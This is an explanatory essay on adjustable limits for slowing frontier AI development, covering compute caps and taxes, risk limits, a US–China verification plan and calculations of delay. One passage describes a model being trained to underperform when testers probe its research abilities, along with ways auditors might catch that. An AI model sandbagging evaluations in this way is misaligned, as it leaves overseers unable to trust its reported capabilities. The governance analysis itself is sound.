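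An adjustable cap is valuable in this model because regulators can change the cap but can't reduce the technology's scale once it has grown. If they could reduce it after bad news, they would have less reason to hold it back beforehand. Suppose a cap allows a scale of 4 this year and, depending on the news, either 4 or 10 next year. After bad news, the scale stays at 4 instead of 10. After good news, society has lost only one year's benefit from the additional 6. A permanent cap of 4 would give up the benefit of those 6 forever, and a fixed schedule rising to 10 would allow the increase even after bad news.

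Waiting can also make a technology safer, for instance by giving researchers time to find a remedy. Koh and Sanguanmoo explain how to account for this by letting a bad technology become good over time, assuming that remedies are no easier to find at larger scales. Under these assumptions, an adaptive speed limit still gives the best guarantee.

The policy with the best guarantee may not give the best result on average, so a regulator who knew roughly what the developer would learn might do better with another policy. The proof also fails if the developer is more cautious than society, for example because it would be liable for most of the harm but capture little of the benefit. Such a developer might move too slowly, and a cap can't make it speed up.

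Adjustable measures can discourage useful work by making future rules uncertain, a drawback the model leaves out. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. A cap that moved according to published criteria would probably create less uncertainty than one that officials could change at will.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. They think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a lot. They add that AI may still be some distance from needing any such policy. Their argument supports a limit that regulators can tighten, but the right limit today might be too high to slow anyone down.

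### Evasion and rivals

The theorems assume the cap holds. If a developer gets around it, for example by using better algorithms to make up for a limit on compute, the regulator also loses some of the evidence it needs to set the next cap.

The theorems also assume a single developer. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a rival may deploy the same system while the first company waits. The rival would take all the benefit if the system is safe, and the first company would suffer the full harm if it isn't. Waiting is worth 8.55 to the first company if the rival also waits, but −2.5 if the rival deploys. If the chance of the rival deploying exceeds about 14%, the first company does better by deploying now.

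*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem as a race between two companies whose research could cause a disaster that ends both businesses. A company that stops keeps the technology it has but earns less as its rival advances. When the danger is high enough relative to the profits, each company would stop if the other did. If each can immediately see the other stop, both will stop by a predictable point, but if they find out too slowly, they may keep racing until the disaster happens.

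In the model, if each company thinks it sufficiently likely that its rival will never stop, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, more transparency can at first make matters worse, because a company that can quickly detect that its rival has stopped is tempted to let the rival stop first. Very fast detection removes this problem. This suggests that a speed limit must cover every developer close to the danger, and that each must be able to check quickly that the others are complying. But companies in the model can only continue at full speed or stop forever, so it doesn't show whether a mild slowdown would be easier to agree on.

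### When extra time adds danger

The worked example assumes that waiting is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that it isn't if dangerous technology already exists. They distinguish state risk, which builds up for as long as the world remains at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from the experiments that lead to the next level. Nuclear weapons create state risk because every year brings another chance of war. If a stage of technology carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is nearly 10% over ten years and about half that over five.

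Growth may also make people spend more on safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the risk may rise at first and later fall. Economists call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that speeding up technology across all sectors tends to lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. They acknowledge that sufficiently bad policy, or enough added risk from the acceleration itself, could reverse this result.

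The second exception is the important one for AI. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), total transition risk doesn't change if faster growth only brings the same experiments forward. But if doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the danger per year, faster growth raises the total. The safest rate of growth may then be limited, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

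A simple formula shows what this could mean for a mild slowdown. Let s be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1, and suppose that:

total risk = a / s + b × s

Here a is the state risk and b is the transition risk, both at today's speed. Slowing by 20% lowers total risk only if b is more than 1.25 times a. If a is 2% and b is 8%, the total falls from 10% to 8.9%. If a is 8% and b is 2%, it rises from 10% to 11.6%. If transition risk doesn't depend on speed, slowing down only adds state risk, unless people use the extra time to make AI safer.

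Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about technology in general, while a slowdown measure would apply only to AI. Slower AI development could give safety researchers time to catch up. Wei Dai has argued that slower growth would help because safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, according to a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work. A slowdown would help in this way only if safety research slowed less than the rest of AI development.

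*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how productive that research would have to be. Gan models a company taking AI from being able to automate software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk.

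In this scenario, the regulator wants to keep the monthly risk to about 1% without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Safety research must therefore make the final system about 57 times safer within 30 months. This would take at least 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes, with all of the company's compute devoted to safety. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

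One policy is to put all compute into safety research first and then develop AI at the original pace. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, and all of it in the first two. If the research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of it is enough, and customers lose about 4% over five years. So customers can lose little from a delay if safety research is productive, but otherwise even a year may not be enough. This doesn't show that a steady slowdown is best, because the plan is a pause followed by full-speed development.

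### The cost to people alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most forceful case against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might develop medicine that could prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only people who are already alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy even with a 97% chance that it killed everyone, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If it extended lives by only 20 years, the break-even risk would be about 33%.

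These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In the simplest version, the best time to wait is:

t = (1 / r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial chance of catastrophe and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence are m₀ (2.5%) and m₁ (0.07%). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay. Roughly speaking, another year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year but would have survived the launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for different starting points:

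| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the initial risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. Waits are shorter when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and usually when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The best wait also depends on other assumptions. At a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, valuing future years 3% less for each year of delay lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately.

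Bostrom expects time for safety research to be most useful once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they fully deploy it, because they can then study the system itself. The paper's rough advice is to reach that point quickly and then be ready to slow down, perhaps for months or a few years. Like the critical-window argument, this favors a delay close to the time of danger. But it counts against a slowdown that starts years earlier, and in some of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan is to speed up first.

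He also warns that a badly timed or designed pause could backfire. People might decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one, a national security exemption could move AI work into the military, or a short pause could turn into a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead by pausing, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A gradual measure might avoid some of these problems but would share others, including the risk that officials never withdraw it.

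A mild slowdown that cut the rate of progress by 10% for five years would delay superintelligence by about half a year. In Bostrom's model, if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, that delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about one percentage point. This would be difficult for a weak measure to achieve, but it might be possible.

The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which is one divided by the 40 years that people have left on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or only about 0.75% of the world's population. Today's rate is lower because most people alive are not yet old, and it will rise over the coming decades as they age. At today's rate, the half-year delay would need to lower the risk by only about 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

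There are also options besides superintelligence and today's medicine. Less powerful or more specialised AI could help develop treatments, and better tools for reasoning and cooperation could help people make a wiser decision about superintelligence later. If better treatments halved the death rate in Bostrom's formula, the best wait would grow from 8 months to about 6.6 years, assuming a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. Bostrom accepts that major medical advances could justify a longer wait, but doubts they would arrive quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to spread. In his more detailed model, where safety research slows after rapid early progress and people value the future less, even a very large fall in the death rate lengthens the best wait only modestly.

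The answer depends even more on whether future generations count. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of superintelligence against the other risks that build up while humanity waits for it. Suppose those other risks pose a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and the only goal is for humanity to survive. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's model. Humanity would still go ahead with a risk of about 1%, and Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations for later work and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

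### Trading survival for growth

If AI's main benefit is higher income, there is less reason to hurry. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers how long society should use an AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, a tenfold rise in income would justify up to a 28% chance of extinction, and a hundredfold rise up to 43%. Another common assumption is that extra income loses its value faster, with the value of an extra dollar falling to a quarter each time income doubles. In that case, no rise in income, however large, would justify a risk above 14%.

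Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. If each year counts equally, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify up to a 50% risk, even with no increase in income. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on what AI can do for medicine than on how rich it can make people.

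## Which measures can slow AI by an adjustable amount?

A government can cap, tax or attach safety conditions to AI research, individual training runs, the sale of AI services or the building of data centres. felipecalerof would combine a yearly cap on each company's R&D compute, a tax that starts somewhat below the cap, and a separate limit on the size of any one training run. If AI began to cause mass unemployment, he would add a tax on the most capable AI services. He isn't sure that slowing AI will ever be desirable, but he thinks governments should work out how to do it before they need to.

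### Caps on research and training

Companies improve their algorithms mainly by running experiments. If a cap forces a company to run fewer or smaller experiments, the company finds improvements later, and its future models are weaker than they would have been. The effect is delayed because models about to be released rely on discoveries the company has already made. A regulator can strengthen or weaken the measure by changing the cap or how fast it rises.

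To enforce the cap, the regulator needs to know how many arithmetic operations a company used for research, including failed experiments. felipecalerof prefers this measure to money or hours of chip use, which companies could manipulate more easily. Companies already track their compute closely, and the regulator can roughly check a company's figure by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from all the compute the company owns.

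Some uses are hard to classify. A company might run a model to write training data or to help its finance department. felipecalerof would count any compute or purchased AI service if the company controls it and its output helps research. That would include writing the training data but probably not the finance work.

A company could still label research as customer service, or split itself into several firms, each with its own allowance. Even an honest company benefits from discoveries that others publish, so capping each company's research might not slow the field enough. A cap on the field's total research might also be necessary.

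A cap on single training runs prevents a company from cutting back its experiments and putting its whole R&D allowance into one enormous run. It also works sooner than an R&D cap, because it directly limits the scale of the next model. Companies would also find it hard to disguise a huge training run as something else.

A regulator could raise the training cap on a schedule, but the schedule has to allow for better algorithms, which get more out of a run of the same size. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a cap that doubles every year lets effective compute grow sixfold a year. felipecalerof suggests the cap could keep rising until larger runs become physically impractical, for example because of delays in moving data between chips, at which point removing it wouldn't set off a sudden burst of progress.

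### When a tax suits better than a cap

felipecalerof chooses between caps and taxes in the way economists do for pollution. A cap suits harm that jumps once an activity passes some level, because going slightly over could be disastrous and the regulator needs to control the amount directly. If the goal is to prevent training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a cap does exactly that, whereas officials could only guess what tax rate would have the same effect.

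A tax suits harm that rises smoothly with compute use, because slightly exceeding the ideal amount does little damage and the greater danger may be a cap so strict that it ruins companies. With a tax, the government knows roughly the cost to the industry but not how much compute companies will use. felipecalerof would therefore use caps against misalignment and catastrophic misuse, and taxes against broader social disruption. His tax would apply only above a certain level of use, so small companies would pay nothing, and the rate would rise with use beyond that level.

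A tax also raises money that governments can spend on preparing for AI, and it lets companies drop their less valuable research and continue the research they value most. But that research may also be the most dangerous, especially if it helps AI speed up its own development. Tradable permits, which governments use to limit carbon emissions, have a similar problem. A tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, but a unit of compute is likely to be more dangerous at a frontier developer than at a startup. If startups sold their permits to frontier developers, the risk could rise even though total compute stayed the same.

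A fixed tax weakens as AI becomes more valuable. Suppose a developer would buy A units of compute without a tax, and that if it buys q units, the last one is worth A/q times its price. With a tax at rate t, it stops buying when A/q equals 1 + t, so:

q = A / (1 + t)

A 50% tax makes the developer buy a third less compute than it would without the tax. If the amount it would buy without the tax doubles every year, the amount it buys with the tax also doubles every year, so the tax delays the developer by about seven months at the start and causes no further delay. Holding its growth to 50% a year would require raising the tax every year. If the developer used 100 units last year and would use 200 this year without a tax, the tax would have to be 33% in the first year, 78% in the second and 137% in the third.

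Real developers may not respond this neatly, but a tax has to keep rising to keep slowing AI. felipecalerof sees some benefit in the tax's weakening effect, because companies can keep expanding as AI becomes more valuable, so less unused progress builds up than under a fixed cap.

### An illustrative three-year schedule

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer used 100 units of R&D compute last year, at $100 million a unit. Without rules, it would use 200 units in the first year, 400 in the second and 800 in the third. The government plans to cap its use at 160, 240 and 360 units in those years. The developer pays a 50% tax on compute between 75% and 87.5% of the cap, and a 100% tax from there up to the cap. It decides how much compute to buy using the formula above.

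| Year | Use without rules | Cap | 50% tax band | 100% tax band | Actual use | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 160 | 120–140 | 140–160 | 133 | $0.7 billion |
| 2 | 400 | 240 | 180–210 | 210–240 | 210 | $1.5 billion |
| 3, as planned | 800 | 360 | 270–315 | 315–360 | 360 | $6.75 billion |
| 3, after revision | 800 | 240 | 180–210 | 210–240 | 240 | $4.5 billion |

In the first year, the developer stops buying compute partway through the 50% band. In the second, it buys everything in that band but won't pay the 100% rate. By the third, compute is worth so much to the developer that it pays both rates and buys up to the cap.

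Now suppose that during the second year, outside testers find that the developer's newest model can complete month-long research projects without help. The regulator had announced that this result would freeze the cap. The cap therefore stays at 240 in the third year instead of rising to 360, and the developer's R&D compute grows by 14% instead of 71%. The government also collects a third less tax than planned, so a government that relied on the money would have a reason not to tighten the cap.

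### Larger allowances for safer developers

felipecalerof would also let a company exceed the normal R&D cap if it has an approved safety case for managing faster growth in capabilities. In the example, the regulator might allow 280 units in the third year instead of 240 if the developer could show that it had the new research ability under control. Safety work would then earn a company more compute, so it would have a commercial reason to do more of it.

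The regulator can adjust the measure by changing how much extra compute it offers or how strong the evidence must be. This is milder than Carlsmith's proposal, in which a company without an approved safety case can't proceed at all. But the regulator has to judge the quality of an argument instead of counting operations, and companies will become good at writing persuasive arguments. If the regulator approves a bad argument, the measure speeds up a developer it should have slowed.

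### Measures on products and data centres

felipecalerof's deployment tax would charge more for more capable AI. Employers would adopt the most capable systems more slowly or choose weaker ones, and fewer workers would lose their jobs at the same time. The frontier itself would barely slow.

Taxing more capable systems at a higher rate assumes that they are more likely to replace workers than to assist them. felipecalerof proposes that governments check this assumption against employment data. If job losses depended on how much companies used AI, regardless of its capability, a flat tax would work better. If AI wasn't replacing workers, there would be no need for a tax. Governments would also need a way to rank systems by capability, and the compute a system uses to answer a query is only a rough guide to capability. Competition from open-weight models would limit how high the tax could go.

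He thinks a flat tax on all AI use would do little about misalignment or catastrophic misuse, because those dangers come mostly from how capable the best models are and less from how widely people use them.

Staged release means giving a new model to a small group first and widening access over time. The developer can adjust how many people get the model, which functions they can use and how long each stage lasts, based on test results and reports of misuse. This can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but it barely slows frontier development, because the developer can use the model for its own research from the first day. It stops working if someone steals the model or a competitor publishes a similar one.

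Limits on new data centres or their power supply restrict all compute, whatever its use. Large buildings and power connections are easy to see, so these limits need less inspection inside companies than a cap on research does. But they are hard to adjust quickly, because existing data centres keep running and new ones take time to build once the government lifts the limit. A company short of compute might also keep its research going and serve fewer customers, which would slow AI's spread more than its development.

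felipecalerof opposes such moratoriums because they would hold back the spread of less capable AI, along with specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also regard broad bans on data centres as a poor response, and worry that a political backlash against AI could produce them.

### A plan for the United States

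In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, four proposals that its staff put together in under a week. The staff would start with the simplest and move towards ones that could work better but are harder to carry out. The first is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could generate training data before the pause, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run during it.

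The second proposal would let companies resume training but require them to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The government would raise or lower these shares after measuring how fast capabilities were growing. Companies would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, since either would let work done for customers contribute to the companies' own research.

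Most research is relevant to both safety and capabilities, so auditors would find it hard to tell whether a company was spending the 25% on safety. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish nearly all the code and results from that share. A company that used it for capabilities research would do all the work and share the benefits with its competitors. However, a company might keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. For this reason, the project would begin with a 5% minimum, which would do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked.

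The third proposal, an alternative to the second, would ban companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after it finished training. This would slow AI R&D feedback, because a company's newest model couldn't immediately help build the next one. The government could adjust the rule by changing the number of months.

The nine-month delay would have little effect while AI contributes little to research, but a much larger one if AI began to improve itself rapidly. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore expect the rule to be a small burden. The public could also get access to a model before the company's own researchers do, which would reverse the usual order and give society more time to respond. However, auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and every exemption for safety work would make this harder.

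The fourth proposal, which the AI Futures Project considers ideal if done well, is a limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a limit, such as 1% a month. A company could meet the limit without slowing down, for instance by withdrawing a model that behaved badly or choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. By contrast, a fixed share of compute mainly slows the early stages of AI automating its own research, when the project thinks extra time is less valuable.

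The 1% figure comes from the 18-month scenario that Gan also uses, in which regulation reduces the chance of AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies, each with a constant and independent risk of 1% a month, would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. If regulation stretched the process to 30 months, their combined risk would be about 60%, and each company would have to stay below 0.6% a month to keep it at 40%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even 1% is high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

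Nobody has a reliable way to measure such a risk. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Limits on compute are cruder but harder to abuse, because they apply equally to every frontier company and violations are easier to prove.

The main objection to all four proposals is that China might not slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing only American development could gain about a year at most, and it would relax the limits if China sped up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is more optimistic. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack considers this more important than a few months' lead in research. His argument fits the 70% minimum well because American companies would keep their chips and could return them to research if necessary.

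### A verified slowdown with China

*AI 2040: Plan A*, an international plan that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario of what the project thinks governments should do, rather than what it expects them to do. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios that the aim was to spread development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

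Under Plan A, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some writing to the plan. This is possible because only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments would then locate existing chips using sales records and searches for large data centres, which would find 98.5% of them by the plan's estimate. The chips would go to licensed data centres, where inspectors from both countries could monitor how companies used them.

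Large-scale AI research would first stop for about six months in 2029. When it resumed, companies could train new models up to a shared capability limit, which both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount. The *ai 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, compares four ways of handling research secrets and recommends making all AI research public. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, governments would then discuss any work that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it.

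In the mid-2030s, development would pause again when AI reached about the level of the best human experts. Governments would keep these systems in guarded data centres, monitored by people and other AI systems, and use them to work on making more powerful AI safe. The countries would also limit economic growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and letting companies trade permits for it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader. Plan A therefore includes two long pauses, and the adjustable limit applies mainly between them.

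Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Arms agreements tend to break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed could eventually let a secret project build superintelligence, though by the plan's estimate this would take more than ten years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until much smaller computers could train dangerous systems. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer chips were on course to double, for example, governments might have to ration them or require designs that can't train AI.

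The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the most serious criticism of Plan A as a way of adjusting the pace, arguing that the plan has no decision procedures. The plan explains in detail how each government would see what the other was doing, but governments that see the same evidence may still disagree about whether to raise the limit. Without a rule for settling such disagreements, the limit could stay unchanged for years, or the deal could collapse.

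In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the United States could carry out its side of the plan. A president would need cooperation from Congress, courts, states and private companies, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. He also argues that fear of AI doesn't give a government the specific skills and institutions needed to regulate it. Semafor's *View* likens the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and self-interest.

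Publishing all research also helps any secret project, and the transparency supplement says that this option gives up on keeping algorithms secret. The Plan A team is still unsure how quickly such a project could advance. Another supplement, *additional research for plan a*, says that many team members had different intuitions about this while writing. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at only 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

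### Who decides when to tighten or loosen?

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a constant 10% limit on the share of compute that goes to AI research, from conditional pacing, which depends on test results or estimates of risk. Unconditional pacing is simpler because it requires no decisions after it starts, but it can't respond to good or bad news.

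The automatic thresholds that felipecalerof suggests would depend on the risk. For misalignment and misuse, he would use tests of what models can do and how they behave. For unemployment, he would use job data and early signs that AI is about to replace workers. To detect AI rapidly improving itself, he would combine measures such as how much AI speeds up a company's researchers, what share of its compute goes to AI systems working on research, and how fast scores on capability tests are rising.

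Automatic thresholds are fast and hard to lobby against, but companies could try to manipulate the tests, for example by training a model to perform badly when testers examine its research abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on research tasks to see what it can do, and by using AI to search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

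A preset schedule is easier for companies to plan around, but it requires officials to forecast AI progress years ahead. A regulator who decides case by case can use evidence that nobody anticipated, but may act too late or give in to pressure. A reasonable combination would tighten limits automatically and loosen them only after a review, because limits that are too strict are easier to correct than ones that are too loose.

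Fist, Khan and colleagues also favour thresholds in a two-part series for the economics blog Noahpinion, written in response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The group would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If AI crossed that threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

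Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparations that would cost little even if automated research turned out to be harmless. They also want any policy to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious developers at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that others could misuse. The AI Futures Project's 70% minimum would help existing AI spread, because it sends more compute to customers, whereas a data-centre moratorium would slow that spread. The risk limit would create the regulator most open to misuse, because so much depends on the assessors' judgement.

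The AI Futures Project sets its threshold for slowing down aggressively at the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its staff's median estimates for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some of them think aggressive measures would already be clearly worthwhile, and others think the effect of such measures now would be neutral or slightly good. They all support trying out moderate measures immediately, partly because a government that waits for the threshold may not agree that AI has reached it until after even more dangerous systems exist.

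### What inspectors can verify

A regulator can't adjust a limit on compute without knowing how companies use their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposed a system for reporting this. Each company would log every job on its AI chips, recording who ran it, which model it used and how long it took. The company would convert its use of different kinds of chips into a common unit and classify each job by whether it helped improve capabilities. It would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

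In Larsen and Dean's example, an unrestricted company uses nearly two-thirds of its compute to improve capabilities and about a fifth to serve customers. After the government steps in, about a fifth goes to capabilities and about half to customers. They estimate that a 15% limit on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

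Lifland argues that almost every other measure needs this kind of record too. To enforce the nine-month delay, for example, auditors must know that no newer model is doing research anywhere in the company. They have to check that the company is using its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute. Requiring approval for large training runs lets unused algorithmic improvements build up while companies wait, so the regulator has to limit research compute as well.

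The basic version of the system would not be reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Larsen and Dean think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra checks. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% limit on capabilities research could report 15% but use 21%, which is 40% more than allowed. The error would also be larger than the 5% that the August proposal leaves for this research. Very strict limits therefore need much more accurate checks than mild ones.

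Verification is harder between rival countries because neither trusts the other's companies or auditors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could start checking chip locations immediately if countries let them into data centres. The alternative is to have the chips report their own locations.

Existing security features can also show that nobody has tampered with the code on a chip and that the chip has loaded the expected model, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. But this requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and it offers little protection against someone with physical access and enough skill to interfere with the hardware, such as a government that controls a data centre covered by a slowdown agreement.

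*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes equipment that countries could add to existing data centres. Devices on the network cables would record what went in and out, and trusted computers would rerun some of the work to check it against the record. Inspectors could also wipe the chips' memory to remove any hidden work. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A needs one to two years to be ready. The AI Futures Project warns that if governments agreed to slow down before it is ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

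## How much delay does a small slowdown add up to?

A measure that slows AI progress by 20% would delay a milestone three years away by nine months, if the slowdown stayed at 20% until the milestone was reached. The delay grows with the distance to the milestone, so a mild measure can cause more delay than a short pause. In practice the delay will often be smaller, because most measures restrict only one of the things that drive progress, and the others keep improving.

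### The basic calculation

Suppose AI would reach some level of capability in T years, and a measure cuts the pace of progress by a fraction f throughout. Progress then runs at 1 − f of its normal speed, so:

time to the milestone = T / (1 − f)

delay = T / (1 − f) − T = fT / (1 − f)

| Measure | Milestone due in 1 year | Due in 3 years | Due in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 1.3 months | 4 months | 6.7 months |
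| 20% slower | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 30% slower | 5.1 months | 15.4 months | 25.7 months |
| One six-month pause | At most 6 months | At most 6 months | At most 6 months |

The pause delays any milestone by at most six months, because development stops once and then resumes at its old speed or faster. A 30% slowdown causes more delay than the pause for any milestone more than 14 months away. A 20% slowdown does so for milestones more than two years away, and a 10% slowdown for those more than four and a half years away.

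A 10% slowdown that ends after exactly five years causes a delay of six months. The figure in the table is 6.7 months because there the slowdown stays in force during the delay as well.

Progress doesn't have to be steady for this to work. Let v(c) be the speed at which capability rises when it is at level c. The time needed to reach the milestone is then:

T = ∫ dc / v(c)

If a measure multiplies v by 1 − f at every level, it divides the whole integral by 1 − f, whatever the shape of v. For example, a 20% slowdown makes every step take 25% longer, so the total time is 25% longer, even if progress speeds up enormously towards the end.

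But a slowdown adds the least time to the stages that AI passes through fastest. If the last and most dangerous stage would take two months at full speed, a 20% slowdown makes it two weeks longer.

### Inputs that improve on their own schedule

The calculation assumes that the pace of progress depends only on how capable AI already is. But some inputs, such as the supply and quality of chips, improve over time regardless of AI's capability. A developer that reaches each level of capability later will have more and better chips by then, which cancels part of the slowdown.

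Suppose outside improvements double the pace of progress every year, whatever AI developers do. A 20% slowdown would then delay a milestone three years away by 3.4 months, compared with nine months if the pace were constant. It would delay a milestone five years away by 3.8 months, compared with 15. However distant the milestone, the delay stays just under four months, because that is how long outside improvements take to raise the pace by 25%.

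The formula still holds if AI speeds up its own development, but if the speed-up comes from outside, a constant measure soon stops adding delay. To continue adding delay, the measure has to be tightened repeatedly, like the tax on compute in the earlier example.

Chip supply is a mix of the two. Better AI attracts money, which buys more chips, so slowing AI should also slow the growth of compute somewhat. felipecalerof points out that manufacturers improve chips partly through practice and large-scale production, so a slowdown lasting several years could also make the chips themselves improve more slowly. This would bring the delay closer to the formula's result, but probably only after some years.

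### Example: compute grows fourfold instead of fivefold

Suppose developers would increase their compute fivefold every year, and a rule holds them to fourfold. After three years they have 64 times as much as at the start instead of 125 times, or about half. This sounds like a severe restriction, but compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, so developers reach 125 times just under six months late. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the rule has cut the growth rate by 14%:

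f = 1 − ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.14

Capability depends on effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year regardless of the rule, effective compute grows 12-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and the delay after three years falls to a little over three months. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the delay is about two months. The delay reaches the full six months only if the rule slows algorithmic progress by the same proportion as compute growth.

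### Example: task length doubles every five months instead of four

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress with a "time horizon". A system with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) put the doubling time at seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent progress has been faster, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and roughly four months according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

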